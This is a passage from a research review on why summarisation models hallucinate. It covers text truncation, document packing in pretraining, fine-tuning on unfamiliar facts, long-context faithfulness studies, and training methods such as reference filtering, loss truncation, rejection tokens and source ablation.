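The table gives the text models' results. SummaC estimates whether sentences in the article support the summary, and QAFactEval checks whether the summary and the article give the same answers to questions. The XSum score is the share of summaries in which a detection program found no hallucination. NQ-Swap is a question-answering test in which the passage contains an altered answer, so the model has to answer from the passage rather than from memory.

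| Test | 2,048 tokens: split | 2,048 tokens: packed | 8,192 tokens: split | 8,192 tokens: packed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail, SummaC | 32.8% | 39.6% | 48.9% | 49.7% |
| CNN/Daily Mail, QAFactEval | 3.35 | 3.77 | 4.14 | 4.22 |
| XSum, no hallucination found | 86.2% | 85.6% | 84.5% | 85.8% |
| NQ-Swap, correct answers | 45.6% | 51.0% | 47.1% | 50.0% |

Packing improved faithfulness on CNN/Daily Mail, though the SummaC gain at 8,192 tokens was not statistically significant. On XSum, the packed model did slightly worse at 2,048 tokens and slightly better at 8,192. Neither difference was significant, perhaps because one-sentence summaries leave less room for unsupported claims.

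In the CNN/Daily Mail result at 2,048 tokens, the split model wrote 4.9 sentences on average and the packed model wrote 3.1, although the instructions were to write three. Some of the difference in faithfulness may come from the extra sentences.

NQ-Swap is better evidence of carry-over, since the answer is always in the passage and is easy to check. Models trained on more broken documents were less likely to use the passage's answer. The gap was smaller at 8,192 tokens, where joining and splitting makes a quarter as many cuts, as we would expect if the cuts caused it.

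The paired models also differed in that only the split model could use one document to predict the next in the same sequence. Ding and colleagues therefore trained a third model at 2,048 tokens on joined and split documents, but without this access. The average score on NQ-Swap and a similar test was 40.6% for the split model, 42.4% for the third model and 46.3% for the packed model. Blocking access therefore explains about a third of the packed model's gain. It doesn't explain the better summaries, because the third model had the lowest ROUGE-2 of the three. Ding and colleagues do not give faithfulness scores for the third model.

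The abstract's figure of "up to 58.3%" less hallucination comes from testing the code models on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, not from summarisation. The researchers counted programs that used a name, such as a variable's, without defining it. The share fell from 9.52% with splitting to 3.97% with packing, a relative reduction of 58.3%. On another set of tasks it fell from 5.10% to 2.41%.

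These undefined-name errors still resemble carry-over. When a program is split in two, the second half often uses names defined in the first. A model trained on many such halves will sometimes write a whole program using names it hasn't defined, as though the definitions were out of view, even though the task it was given is complete. Software can count undefined names reliably, unlike invented details in a summary.

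Pretraining differs from summarising truncated news. Multi-News models lose the ends of articles, while the harm in pretraining falls mainly on fragments that have lost their beginnings. Truncation also affects every Multi-News cluster above the limit in the same way, and the reference summary draws on the whole cluster. Ding and colleagues' results make it more plausible that the effect carries over to summarisation, but they don't show how large it would be in BART.

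### Missing from the source or missing from memory

A model can lack a fact because it was missing from the input or because the model never learned it. Leo Gao's essay *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) treats both gaps as one problem. Gao writes that in either case the imitation "fails silently", since nothing in the output shows that the model was guessing.

For summarisation, though, it matters where the fact is missing from:

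| | The model remembers the fact | The model does not remember it |
|---|---|---|
| In the source it reads | It can copy the fact | It can copy the fact |
| Not in the source | It can add the fact, which is true but unsupported | It has to guess |

No model has memorised the death toll of a new explosion, but that does no harm if the source reports it. A fact that the model has memorised, such as the year of the London mayoral election, is still a hallucination if the article doesn't give it. Experiments on memory usually provide no source, so they cover only cases where the fact is missing from the source.

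### Training on facts the model does not know

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) trained Google's PaLM 2-S to answer short factual questions, such as where a place is located. Before training, they asked it each question many times with different examples in the prompt. They called a fact unknown if the model never gave the right answer, and highly known if its most likely answer was right with every prompt.

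The model learned unknown facts more slowly than known ones, and its accuracy fell late in training. When it trained only on unknown facts and stopped at the best point, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it answered 95.6% of new questions about highly known facts correctly, but after 50 passes it answered only 55.8% correctly. A model trained on highly known facts stayed above 98% throughout. Training on unknown facts also increased errors on other subjects. For example, training on the locations of unfamiliar places led to more errors about who had founded a company.

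This looks very much like carry-over in memory, since the model made mistakes about facts it had known before. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that it had probably learned a general behaviour of answering without any basis in its knowledge.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found a more limited effect in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They trained Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer to unfamiliar questions was B half the time and C the other half. The model's predictions on new unfamiliar questions moved towards the same even split, but it still favoured the right answer on familiar ones. Kang and colleagues call this fallback a "blind guess", meaning the single set of probabilities that gives the lowest loss over all unfamiliar examples. This is the same averaging as in the explosion example, except that nothing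 in the question narrows the guess.

They could also change the guess by relabelling unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know". The model then gave that answer more often as new questions became less familiar. When they used the same number of these labels regardless of familiarity, its answers did not vary in this way. In the first case, the model had evidently learned to distinguish familiar questions from unfamiliar ones, much as an ideal summariser would distinguish a source that contains a fact from one that doesn't.

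The two studies are compatible if the length of training matters. Dreyer and colleagues trained BART for only five passes over the data, and Gekhman and colleagues' model also kept nearly all of its well-known facts early in training. The harm can begin sooner in other models, so short training is not guaranteed to be safe.

#### Habit or interference?

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested the learned-habit explanation in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They repeated the experiment with newer models and again found that accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points on facts the models had known. This time the decline began after one or two passes. Accuracy remained stable when they left out the unknown facts.

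They then taught a model invented facts about two kinds of places, some with plausible names, such as "Bergadena", and others with random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42". Only the plausible names did much harm. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. With random codes, it forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. A habit of answering without knowledge should have done the same damage in both cases, because the model didn't know either kind of fact beforehand.

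Kaplan and colleagues conclude that interference is a main cause. The model stores similar names in similar ways, so changing what it stores about one can damage what it stores about another. They reduced the loss to about 2 points by penalising the model for moving away from its earlier predictions, and it still learned the new facts.

This weakens the comparison with truncated news articles. Interference damages what a model remembers, whereas a summariser with a complete source can read the facts it needs. A model could forget where Milan is and still copy the location correctly from an article.

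Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, offer a possible link between memory and reading. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They taught a model the facts about 2,000 of them, then trained it to answer questions. When every training question about an attribute, such as university, concerned unfamiliar people, the model's accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for the people it knew. Even a few such questions severely reduced accuracy if the training included none about known people for the same attribute. Mixing in questions about known people made the decline much more gradual.

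If summarisers behave similarly, they would be most likely to hallucinate the types of detail that truncation nearly always removes. Training would still give the model practice in finding details that are sometimes visible. Nobody has shown this for Multi-News, but it fits the loss calculation for death tolls that are visible in half of the clusters.

Dang and colleagues also measured how much weight the model gave to the person's name in the question. As the share of unknown facts rose, this weight fell and errors increased. Finishing the training with some known facts restored the weight and removed most of the errors. A summariser that gave less weight to the key words in its input could overlook facts even in a complete source, which would be carry-over.

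However, the evidence that the lost attention causes the errors is mixed. When the researchers added a penalty to keep the model's attention stable, it made fewer errors on a test of real-world facts, but its attention to the names in those questions fell even further. The questions also came without a source text, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would have ignored an answer in one.

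## Does invention stop when the model can read the whole source?

Invention does not stop when a model can read the whole source, so missing text may not be the main cause of hallucination. In an early experiment, longer inputs removed about four fifths of the invented content in summaries of research papers, but only about a quarter in summaries of government reports. Later language models could read several complete news articles at once, but they still made unsupported statements.

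### Reading more of a long document

In *Efficient Attentions for Long Document Summarization*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2021) trained versions of BART with input limits of 1,024, 5,120 and 10,240 tokens. They used medical research papers, which average 3,049 words, and US government reports, which average 9,409. The lowest limit covers at most a third of an average paper and 11% of an average report. The highest covers all of an average paper but cuts many of the reports.

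Training a standard BART on a document of 10,000 tokens takes about 78 gigabytes of memory for the attention weights alone, so the researchers had the network compare fewer pairs of tokens. At the two higher limits, it compares each source token only with tokens in its own block of text and in one other block. At the highest limit, it also divides the source among the "heads", the parts of the network that use the source during writing. With four heads, for example, two handle the odd-numbered tokens and two handle the even-numbered ones, so together they cover the whole source.

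Two people checked the summaries of 50 documents of each kind, sentence by sentence. They looked for invented content and for false joins, where a model wrongly combines parts of different source sentences. The table gives the share of sentences in which at least one checker found an error.

| Input limit (tokens) | Reports: invented content | Reports: false joins | Papers: invented content | Papers: false joins |
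|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 15.2% | 9.5% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| 5,120 | 11.0% | 9.4% | 4.8% | 9.6% |
| 10,240 | 11.5% | 8.8% | 3.5% | 9.1% |

Invented content fell much more than false joins, as we would expect if missing text mainly leads a model to add things. The location of the errors also fits this explanation, because the improvement was clearest in what the summaries said about the papers' results and conclusions and the reports' recommendations, which usually come late in a document. The model with the lowest limit also tended to make up numbers, like the death toll in the explosion example.

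The drop for research papers is far too large to be chance, but the drop for government reports is less certain. If the generated summaries were about as long as the reference summaries, the difference of 3.7 points between the lowest and highest limits is about 2.3 times its standard error. This ratio overstates the certainty, because errors in the same summary are not independent.

Doubling the limit from 5,120 to 10,240 tokens did not further improve the results for the reports, even though the model could read thousands more tokens. The remaining inventions may have had other causes, or dividing the source among the heads may have cancelled the benefit. As with MN-500 and MN-800, each model had the same limit in training and testing, so the results show the combined effect of truncation at both stages.

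### Language models with several complete articles

Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, tested five language models that could read every article in full: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 72B. They gave each model between 2 and 10 news articles of about 750 words and asked for a bulleted summary of what the articles said about one subtopic. The articles were generated from lists of facts, so the researchers knew which facts each one contained.

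Another language model, GPT-4o mini, compared the bullet points with the relevant facts. A bullet point that matched none of them counted as hallucinated. On average, 20% to 45% of the bullet points in a news summary failed this test, depending on the model and the number of articles. In summaries of conversations, the range was 52% to 75%. For most models, the rate changed by no more than about 5 percentage points between 2 and 10 documents, but they left out more of the relevant facts as the number of documents grew.

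These rates are much higher than the rate of invention because they also include correct statements about the wrong subtopic and empty opening remarks, even when the articles support them. Belem and colleagues therefore sorted some of the errors by hand, using summaries of two documents. The table gives their results for news. The rows add up to more than 100% because an error could belong to more than one category.

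| Model | Errors checked | Adds nothing useful | Ignores the instructions | Misrepresents the articles | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31 | 52% | 39% | 19% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 55 | 62% | 53% | 22% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 47 | 79% | 23% | 11% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 | 60% | 72% | 16% | 4% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 60 | 53% | 87% | 36% | 3% |

Only the last two categories are hallucinations by Dreyer and colleagues' definition. For four of the models, these make up at most about a fifth of the errors. If 45% of the points in a summary fail and a fifth of those misrepresent the articles or invent something, the hallucination rate is about 9%. This is a rough estimate, and Belem and colleagues note that fabrications are hard to spot because they are often slight changes in wording. Still, when given complete articles, the models strayed from the question far more often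 than they made things up.

#### A topic that the articles do not cover

Belem and colleagues also asked about subtopics that fitted the general theme but did not appear in the documents, and told the models to reply "No insights found" when this happened. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a summary anyway up to 79% of the time, and GPT-4o up to 44%. Llama 3.1 did best, but on news it still wrote a summary in about 29% of cases. The models generally gave the correct reply less often as the number of documents increased.

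This resembles what happens when a complete article about an explosion gives no death toll, and even an ideal learner might guess one. But the test measured only whether the models answered, and some of the unwanted summaries may have contained accurate information about a related topic.

### Adding articles one at a time

In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) tested six models on 100 clusters of five articles from Multi-News. The clusters averaged about 4,900 words each. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, two versions of Llama 3.1 and two of Mixtral. Each model summarised the first article, then the first two, and so on up to five. An automatic checker, MiniCheck, compared each summary with the articles that the model had received.

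Most of the models wrote steadily more faithful summaries as the number of articles grew. With research papers, adding sections made the summaries less faithful at first, then more faithful beyond a certain length. Longer sources therefore don't always lead to more errors.

However, the rise on Multi-News may come partly from the scoring. MiniCheck compared each summary sentence with every article separately, and the researchers kept the best score. Each additional article therefore gives an invented sentence another chance to pass by mistake. If that chance is 5% per article and the mistakes are independent, the overall chance is 23% with five articles. The method can also be too strict, because a correct sentence that combines facts from two articles may not be fully supported by either.

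The researchers also compared this scoring method with human ratings of 90 Multi-News summaries. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful summaries, was only 56.6%, compared with 50% for guessing and higher scores on most of the other datasets. The upward trend on Multi-News is therefore weak evidence that additional articles prevent invention.

Wan and colleagues also found that models tend to be less faithful to documents in the middle of the input than to those at the beginning or end. On Multi-News, GPT-4o scored 92.2% with the articles in their original order and 89.0% with the most important ones in the middle. The difference is small, but it illustrates a separate problem, which is that a model can have the relevant text in its input and still use it poorly.

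### Errors near the end of long summaries

The length of the summary matters too. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had models summarise Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The long summaries could be up to 30% as long as the source. For Llama 3.1 8B, overall faithfulness stayed between 79% and 87%, with no clear trend as the source grew.

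Faithfulness usually fell towards the end of a summary. The researchers divided each long summary into fifths and scored how well the source supported the facts in each part. With sources of 8,000 tokens, Llama's score fell from 0.76 in the first fifth to 0.61 in the last. Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini showed a similar decline. Mistral 7B was the exception, with summaries that were often as faithful at the end as elsewhere.

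Scores for human-written summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles dipped in the middle but recovered at the end, while Llama's kept falling. The human scores did not fit one explanation Yang and colleagues considered, that the ends of summaries are harder to support because writers tend to put minor details there.

The researchers suggest that as a summary gets longer, a model relies more on its own earlier sentences and less on the source. Llama's attention weights shifted in this direction, but Mistral's did not. The shift in Llama is only a correlation, but it fits Ortega and colleagues' account of self-delusion, in which a model treats its own guesses as evidence. Errors could then build up even if the source was not truncated.

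If long stretches of writing are the problem, summarising a source in parts might help. When Llama summarised sections separately and merged the results, the drop in the last fifth shrank from 10.3 points to 2.0. But Wan and colleagues found that merging separate summaries made GPT-4o's output less faithful overall. The two studies used different models, documents and scores, so it is unclear when merging helps.

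Even Yang and colleagues' short summaries, of 100 to 200 words, became less faithful towards the end for every model except Mistral. The average Multi-News reference summary is longer, so some of the errors in long news summaries may come from their length, whether or not the articles are truncated.

### Measurements from late 2025 and 2026

Newer models also hallucinate when they have the full text. In late 2025, Vectara, a company that sells hallucination-detection software, published results for summaries of more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens. It told each model to use only the article and judged the summaries with its own detector. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite hallucinated in 3.3% of its summaries, the lowest rate. The rate was 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and above 10% for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.

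Hallucination rates were generally higher for longer articles, but this doesn't show that each statement becomes less reliable as the source gets longer. The test allowed summaries of up to 20% of an article's length, so longer articles could have longer summaries, with more chances for a hallucination. If each sentence has a 1% chance of containing one, a 10-sentence summary has about a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a 30-sentence summary has about a 26% chance.

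Google's FACTS benchmark includes a test of whether long answers are based on supplied documents. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives scores of 69.6% for GPT-5, 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 62.1% for Claude 4.5 Opus. These scores suggest far more failures than Vectara's rates do, but the two tests use different documents, tasks and judges.

In the most recent measurement, *Faithful by Design* (July 2026), Williams had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarise 200 clinical trials for healthcare providers, patients and payers. Across the 1,800 summaries, unsupported claims were the main kind of failure for all three models. Supplying related information from a database of medical research raised an automatic faithfulness score by only 0.013 overall.

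All of these scores are for particular models, and the companies behind them have since released newer ones. The automatic judges are also imperfect. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), also from July, found that leading detectors still had ample room for improvement when checking answers against supplied text, so differences of a few points between models may come partly from the detector.

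None of these tests can show how much of the remaining invention the models learned from incomplete training texts. A model that invents a detail when summarising a complete article may have learned to do so from documents that were split up in pretraining. It may also have relied too much on its own earlier sentences, missed something in the middle of the input or drawn on information memorised in training.

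### Where text is still cut

Input limits are now much higher than BART's, but source text can still be missing during training or use. If it is missing during use, the model may invent details to fill the gap, even if all its training sources were complete.

Software for training language models usually lets users set a maximum length for each example. BART receives the source and the summary separately, so a limit on the source does not shorten the summary. Most newer language models process the two as one sequence, so the effect of a length limit depends on which part the software removes.

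Suppose a source has 6,000 tokens, its summary has 400, and the limit for both together is 4,096. If the software cuts the end of the sequence, it removes the whole summary, and the model learns nothing about summarising from this example. If a developer shortens the source to make room for the summary, only 3,696 of its tokens remain. The model is then trained to reproduce a complete summary with 38% of the source missing, which is the same mismatch as in Multi-News.

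A document may be too long for the model, or an application may set a lower limit to save money. By default, Wan and colleagues truncated any input that exceeded a model's limit. An application may also search a long document and give the model only the passages that seem relevant. If the application doesn't tell users this, they may mistake a summary of part of a document for a summary of all of it.

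A higher input limit doesn't help if the full text is missing from the input. A program that opens a paywalled news article may receive two paragraphs and a request to subscribe. Choi, Yun and colleagues found such messages among the Multi-News training articles. An assistant that receives a page like this from a user's link has to recognise that the article is incomplete.

Vectara's instructions tell the model to reply "I am unable to summarize this text" if content is missing, unreadable, irrelevant or insufficient. Vectara leaves these refusals out of the hallucination rate and reports separately how often each model answers, since a model could otherwise improve its rate by declining difficult articles. But a refusal gives the reader no summary at all, and two paragraphs of a paywalled article may be enough for a short, accurate one, as long as the model doesn't invent the rest.

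## How can a model be trained on cut text without learning to invent?

When a source is too long to use whole, researchers can reduce the mismatch between what the model reads and what it has to write. They can choose more carefully which text to keep, edit the reference summary to match that text, skip the summary words that don't match it during training, or give the model a way to leave a fact out. Editing the reference addresses the cause most directly. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on other kinds of incomplete source, and rarely on truncated news clusters.

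### Choosing which text to keep

The best place to cut depends on where a type of text puts its important facts. In *A Hierarchical Encoding-Decoding Scheme for Abstractive Multi-document Summarization*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) trained models on ten collections and used two truncation rules. For Multi-News, they used the equal-shares rule with a limit of 4,096 tokens. For peer reviews of research papers, they joined the reviews and cut the end of the combined text. Reviews often describe the paper first and give the reviewer's opinion later.

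Suppose two reviews of a paper have 600 words each, their opinions start after 300 words, and the input limit is 600 words. Giving each review an equal share of the limit would keep two descriptions of the paper and no opinions, while cutting the end of the joined text would keep all of the first review. Equal shares work better for two news articles with the main facts at the top. Shen and colleagues also cut the end of the joined text for film reviews. Most of these reviews are a single sentence, so shortening each one could leave a hundred incomplete sentences.

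Researchers can also pick individual sentences to keep. In *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022), Adams, Shing and colleagues cut hospital notes averaging about 7,500 tokens to fit BART's 1,024-token limit by keeping the sentences that overlapped most with the reference summary, in both training and testing. A new patient has no reference summary, so in practice a program would have to predict which sentences matter, and a model trained on near-perfect selections would receive worse ones.

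Some systems, such as REFLECT, select sentences first and then rewrite them. Shen and colleagues list a ROUGE-1 of 49.3 for REFLECT on Multi-News, but they object that sentences taken from several articles don't form a coherent text. This objection is consistent with the extra errors that Koh and colleagues found when they moved sentences out of context.

In Shen and colleagues' own method, BART compares each token only with tokens in the same article, instead of with the whole cluster. A marker at the start of each article collects information about that article and exchanges it with the other markers. While writing the summary, the model uses the markers to set how much weight each article gets.

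This raised ROUGE-1 on Multi-News from 47.4 to 50.0, and people found the new summaries more relevant in a comparison of 50 clusters. Nobody judged factuality, but a program counted how many articles supported each summary sentence, and the average barely changed (from 0.71 to 0.72). The 4,096-token limit also left most clusters uncut, so this was a mild test of truncation. The scheme may help a model keep articles apart, but it can't restore facts that truncation removed.

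### Editing the reference summary

Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, filtered the training data with a program that finds the names of people, places, organisations and events in each reference summary and looks for them in the source. If a name is missing from the source, the program deletes the summary sentence that contains it. If that leaves no summary, it deletes the whole training pair.

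The filter had the largest effect on XSum. An XSum summary is usually the article's opening sentence, and the source is the rest of the article, so the source lacks any names that appear only in that sentence. The filter removed 34% of the training pairs. After retraining, the share of names in BART's summaries that also appear in the source rose from 93.6% to 98.2%, while ROUGE-1 fell only from 45.6 to 45.4. For an article about coffee drinkers in Italy and the Netherlands, the original model had added a comparison with the UK, while the retrained model named no country.

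However, Nan and colleagues tested both models only on the 7,574 of 11,299 articles whose references had passed the same filter. This excluded articles that lacked a name the journalist had used in the reference, where a model is most likely to guess.

Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, used a stricter filter that also covers dates and numbers. Deleting the sentences that failed the filter reduced the share of summaries with at least one unsupported detail from 68.1% to 32.0% on CNN/Daily Mail, but only from 76.9% to 70.0% on XSum. All their models started from a version of BART already trained on unfiltered XSum, which may have limited the improvement on XSum.

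The amount of data lost depends heavily on the filter's rule. Nan and colleagues' rule removed 34% of XSum's training pairs, and Flores and Cohan's removed 46%. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) classed about three quarters of the pairs as suspect. In that study's comparison of equal-sized training sets, the model wrote fewer factual names as the proportion of suspect pairs grew, but its ROUGE scores rose, so choosing training data by ROUGE would favour the worse set.

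Filters based on names also miss many inventions. Nan and colleagues ignore dates and numbers because writers express them in many ways, so an invented death toll would pass. Their program accepts a name if any part of it appears in the source, so that "Obama" matches "Barack Obama". This rule would also let through the invented mayor "Nigel Goldsmith", because the article is about a Goldsmith.

#### Why the filter has to use the kept text

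A filter removes the effect of truncation only if it compares the reference with the text that the model will read. Suppose the kept part of an article reports that an explosion at a paint factory injured fourteen workers. The cut part adds that two of them died. The editor's summary has three sentences:

| Reference sentence | Supported by the full article? | Supported by the kept text? |
|---|---|---|
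| An explosion at a paint factory injured fourteen workers. | Yes | Yes |
| Two of them later died. | Yes | No |
| The factory opened in 1962. | No | No |

If the filter checks the reference summary against the full article, it deletes only the summary's last sentence, and the model is still trained to report two deaths that the cut text doesn't mention. Checking against the cut text removes the last two sentences, so the model learns to report deaths only when its input mentions them. The result depends on the length limit, so researchers who raise it from 500 to 800 words should filter the original references again. Nan and colleagues do not specify whether their program searched the full article or only the part that fit in BART's input.

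The sentence about the deaths contains no names, so catching it requires checking the whole claim. Matsumaru and colleagues did this for headlines with a trained classifier. *mFACE* (2022) applied a similar classifier to news summaries in 45 languages. The share of references it classed as supported ranged from 28% in Punjabi to 69% in Japanese, and was below half in all but three languages. Keeping only the supported references would leave 557 of the 1,313 training pairs in Scottish Gaelic.

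The main danger for Multi-News is that such a program might reject good references, as the very low scores from Jiang and Dreyer's program suggest. Anyone filtering Multi-News this way should first compare the program's decisions with human judgements on a sample.

#### Rewriting instead of deleting

Filtering works poorly when almost every reference has a problem. In the hospital notes that Adams and colleagues used, 59% of reference sentences lacked full support, and filtering reduced about 45,000 training pairs to 6,000. They therefore rewrote the unsupported sentences:

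1. Match each reference sentence with up to five related sentences from the notes.
2. Take the sentences that the notes do support and corrupt them, for example by swapping in other medical terms.
3. Train a model to turn the corrupted sentences back into the originals, using the matched notes.
4. Apply this model to the sentences that really are unsupported, generate ten versions of each, and keep the one with the best score.

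In one reference, a patient with a cough had received Robitussin and codeine, but neither drug was in the matched notes. The rewritten sentence kept the cough, dropped both drugs and added a breathing machine, which was in the notes.

When a model was trained on the original references, 36.8% of the medical terms in its summaries were missing from the notes. Filtering lowered this to 18.4%, and rewriting lowered it to 3.8%. The rule that matched terms to the notes had also helped decide which reference sentences to rewrite, so the score may overstate the benefit of rewriting. A clinician who rated summaries for ten patients also rated the rewritten version highest for consistency with the notes (3.5 out of 5, against 3.2 for filtering and 1.5 for the original), though this version chose between rewrites in a slightly different way. Its coherence was lower, at 2.7 against 3.5, probably because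 the program rewrites each sentence without considering the rest of the summary.

For truncated news, step 1 would have to match sentences only with the kept text. The rewriting model could then replace the mention of the two deaths with another detail from the opening paragraphs.

#### Pairing each part of a summary with its own source

Another approach keeps all the text but divides it between several training examples. Gidiotis and Tsoumakas (2020), in *A Divide-and-Conquer Approach to the Summarization of Long Documents*, match each summary sentence to the sentence in an academic article that shares the longest series of words with it, then assign the summary sentence to that section of the article. The model learns to summarise one section at a time, and a program joins the section summaries. A summary sentence about an experiment's conclusions is paired with the conclusions section,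 so training doesn't penalise the model for leaving it out of a summary of the methods section.

This method matched the best systems of the time on two collections of academic articles. Its main drawback is repetition, because the model summarises each section without access to its summaries of the others. The method also assigns every summary sentence to a section, even if no section supports it. In a news cluster, the separate articles could replace the sections. If an article were still too long, researchers would have to drop the summary sentences whose closest match was in the part they cut.

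### Skipping the words that don't match

The remaining training methods keep the data unchanged and change how the model learns from it. They need a way to distinguish unsupported words from words that are merely hard to predict.

#### Loss truncation

Kang and Hashimoto treat a high loss as a sign of a bad reference. They first train the model on every example, since losses mean little at the start. They then record the losses on the last 10,000 examples and skip any new example whose loss is above a cutoff. For Gigaword headlines, they set the cutoff to skip the 60% with the highest losses. Loss was a useful signal there, because more than 80% of the headlines with a loss above 40 required facts missing from the text.

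People rated the resulting headlines 3.79 on average for factual accuracy, compared with 3.51 for a standard model's headlines and 3.63 for human-written ones. Part of the gain comes from generating many headlines and picking one from the 10% to which the model assigned the highest probability. This selection also made the headlines much more alike, reducing a measure of diversity from 0.88 to 0.12.

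A high loss means that a reference is unusual, which isn't the same as unsupported. In the example of a factory explosion whose toll was cut, 95% of references state a toll. The losses on the relevant words would be:

| What the reference reports | Share of references | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 deaths | 47.5% | 1.07 |
| 2 deaths | 28.5% | 1.81 |
| 5 deaths | 19% | 2.40 |
| No death toll | 5% | 4.32 |

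If the loss on these words alone determined which references were skipped, skipping the 5% with the highest loss would remove every reference that leaves out the toll. Skipping 60% would leave only references with three deaths, and the model would learn to write "3" with complete confidence. In real summaries the other words also affect the loss, so the references would not be ranked as neatly. But when a cut regularly removes the same kind of detail, guessing that detail becomes normal, and loss truncation may strengthen the habit.

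Flores and Cohan found that loss was often a weak signal of unsupported details. After one pass through XSum, references with such details had an average loss of 0.049, against 0.043 for the others. The researchers therefore chose which references to drop using only the losses for names, numbers and similar details. On summaries of medical research, 69.3% of outputs had an unsupported detail after ordinary training, 42.7% after loss truncation and 20.6% after the finer-grained version. But ROUGE also fell, from 44.7 to 37.6 and then 21.8.

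On XSum, the finer version did worse than the original (75.5% against 72.6%). Unsupported names in that dataset were easier to predict than supported ones, so a rule that uses loss to decide which examples to skip tends to skip the wrong ones.

Loss truncation also barely helped with the hospital notes, where Adams and colleagues saw the rate of unsupported terms fall only from 36.8% to 36.3%. They suggest that the model learned to invent during the initial training on all the data and didn't unlearn it afterwards. Fewer than 2,000 references were free of unsupported terms, so little clean data was available. Heavily truncated Multi-News, with its long summaries, may be more like the hospital notes than like Gigaword.

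#### Learning with rejection

Meng Cao, Yue Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization*, add an extra option to the model's vocabulary that means "reject". During training, the model can put probability on this option instead of on the reference's word. If p is the probability of that word and r is the probability of rejection, the loss at that step is:

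loss = −(1 − r) × log(p / (1 − r)) − α × log(1 − r)

Rejecting reduces the first part, the ordinary loss, but increases the second, so the model doesn't learn to reject everything. The setting α controls how heavily rejection is penalised.

The formula also determines how often an ideal model would reject. Let H be the lowest average loss the model could reach on the word without rejecting, using natural logarithms. The average loss is (1 − r) × H − α × log(1 − r), which is lowest at r = 1 − α/H if H is greater than α, and at r = 0 otherwise. With α at 1, as in the main experiment, H is 1.03 for the three possible death tolls, so the model would reject only 3% of the time. If the missing detail were a sum of money with 20 equally likely values, H would be 3.00 and the model would reject 67% of the time.

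Rejection therefore depends on how many possibilities remain, so a supported word that the model finds equally hard to predict is also rejected. Meng Cao and colleagues acknowledge this risk, giving the example of a number that requires arithmetic.

The test covered 835 names and other details in 240 XSum summaries written by BART. The model rejected 77.6% of the unsupported details that were false, 25.4% of the unsupported details that were true, and 13.0% of the details that the source supported. This report counts both unsupported groups as hallucinations, and the model rejected 53% of them overall. Doubling α made it reject fewer correct details, but also fewer false ones (68.7%).

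#### Removing parts of the source

Shuyang Cao, Liang Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Source Ablation for Faithful Summarization*, measure how much the source raises the probability of each summary word. Their method, MUFASSA, calculates the probability with the full input and again with the relevant information removed, and uses the difference as the word's score. For names, it blanks out the names in the source. For verbs and adjectives, it shuffles the source's words, and for most other words it removes the source altogether.

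In one summary about the Scottish politician Kezia Dugdale, the model gave the word "make" a probability of 0.168 with the article and 0.008 with the article's words shuffled. The difference, a score of 0.160, suggests that the word came from the article. The model gave "Kezia" a probability of 0.924 with the article and 0.949 with the names blanked out, so the article had not contributed to the name's high probability.

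The invented probabilities below show how this differs from using the loss.

| Word in the reference | Probability with the source | Probability without the information | Loss (bits) | MUFASSA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported, hard to guess | 0.02 | 0.02 | 5.64 | 0.00 |
| Unsupported, easy to guess | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Supported, hard to predict | 0.30 | 0.01 | 1.74 | 0.29 |
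| Supported, easy to guess anyway | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

Filtering by loss misses unsupported words that are easy to guess, and it may discard supported words that are hard to predict. MUFASSA scores both kinds correctly, but it gives a low score to a supported word that the model could have guessed without the source. Related details can also raise its score for an unsupported word. If the kept text reports a dozen injured, that number makes "3" deaths more likely, and blanking out the number makes "3" less likely again. The "3" then gets a high score even though the kept text gives no death toll.

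During training, the program deletes low-scoring words from the reference. "A 90-year-old man has been reunited with the car" might become "A man has been reunited with the car". The program also removes the deleted words from the context for later words, so the model doesn't learn that it needs them to finish the sentence.

On 80 XSum articles, human ratings of faithfulness rose from 3.32 to 3.59 out of 5, compared with 3.41 for ordinary loss truncation. Coverage of important information also rose, but ROUGE-L fell from 37.2 to 34.7. The method needs extra computation, and it relies on software that labels names and parts of speech, which may not exist for less widely used languages.

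### Letting the model leave a fact out

A model that detects a missing fact still has to write something. An XSum article about a new cancer research centre in Manchester mentions funding but gives no amount. BART's six most likely summaries all said the university had been awarded a sum, each with a different figure, from £1.2m to £5m. Choosing among the six couldn't help, because they all opened with wording that required an amount.

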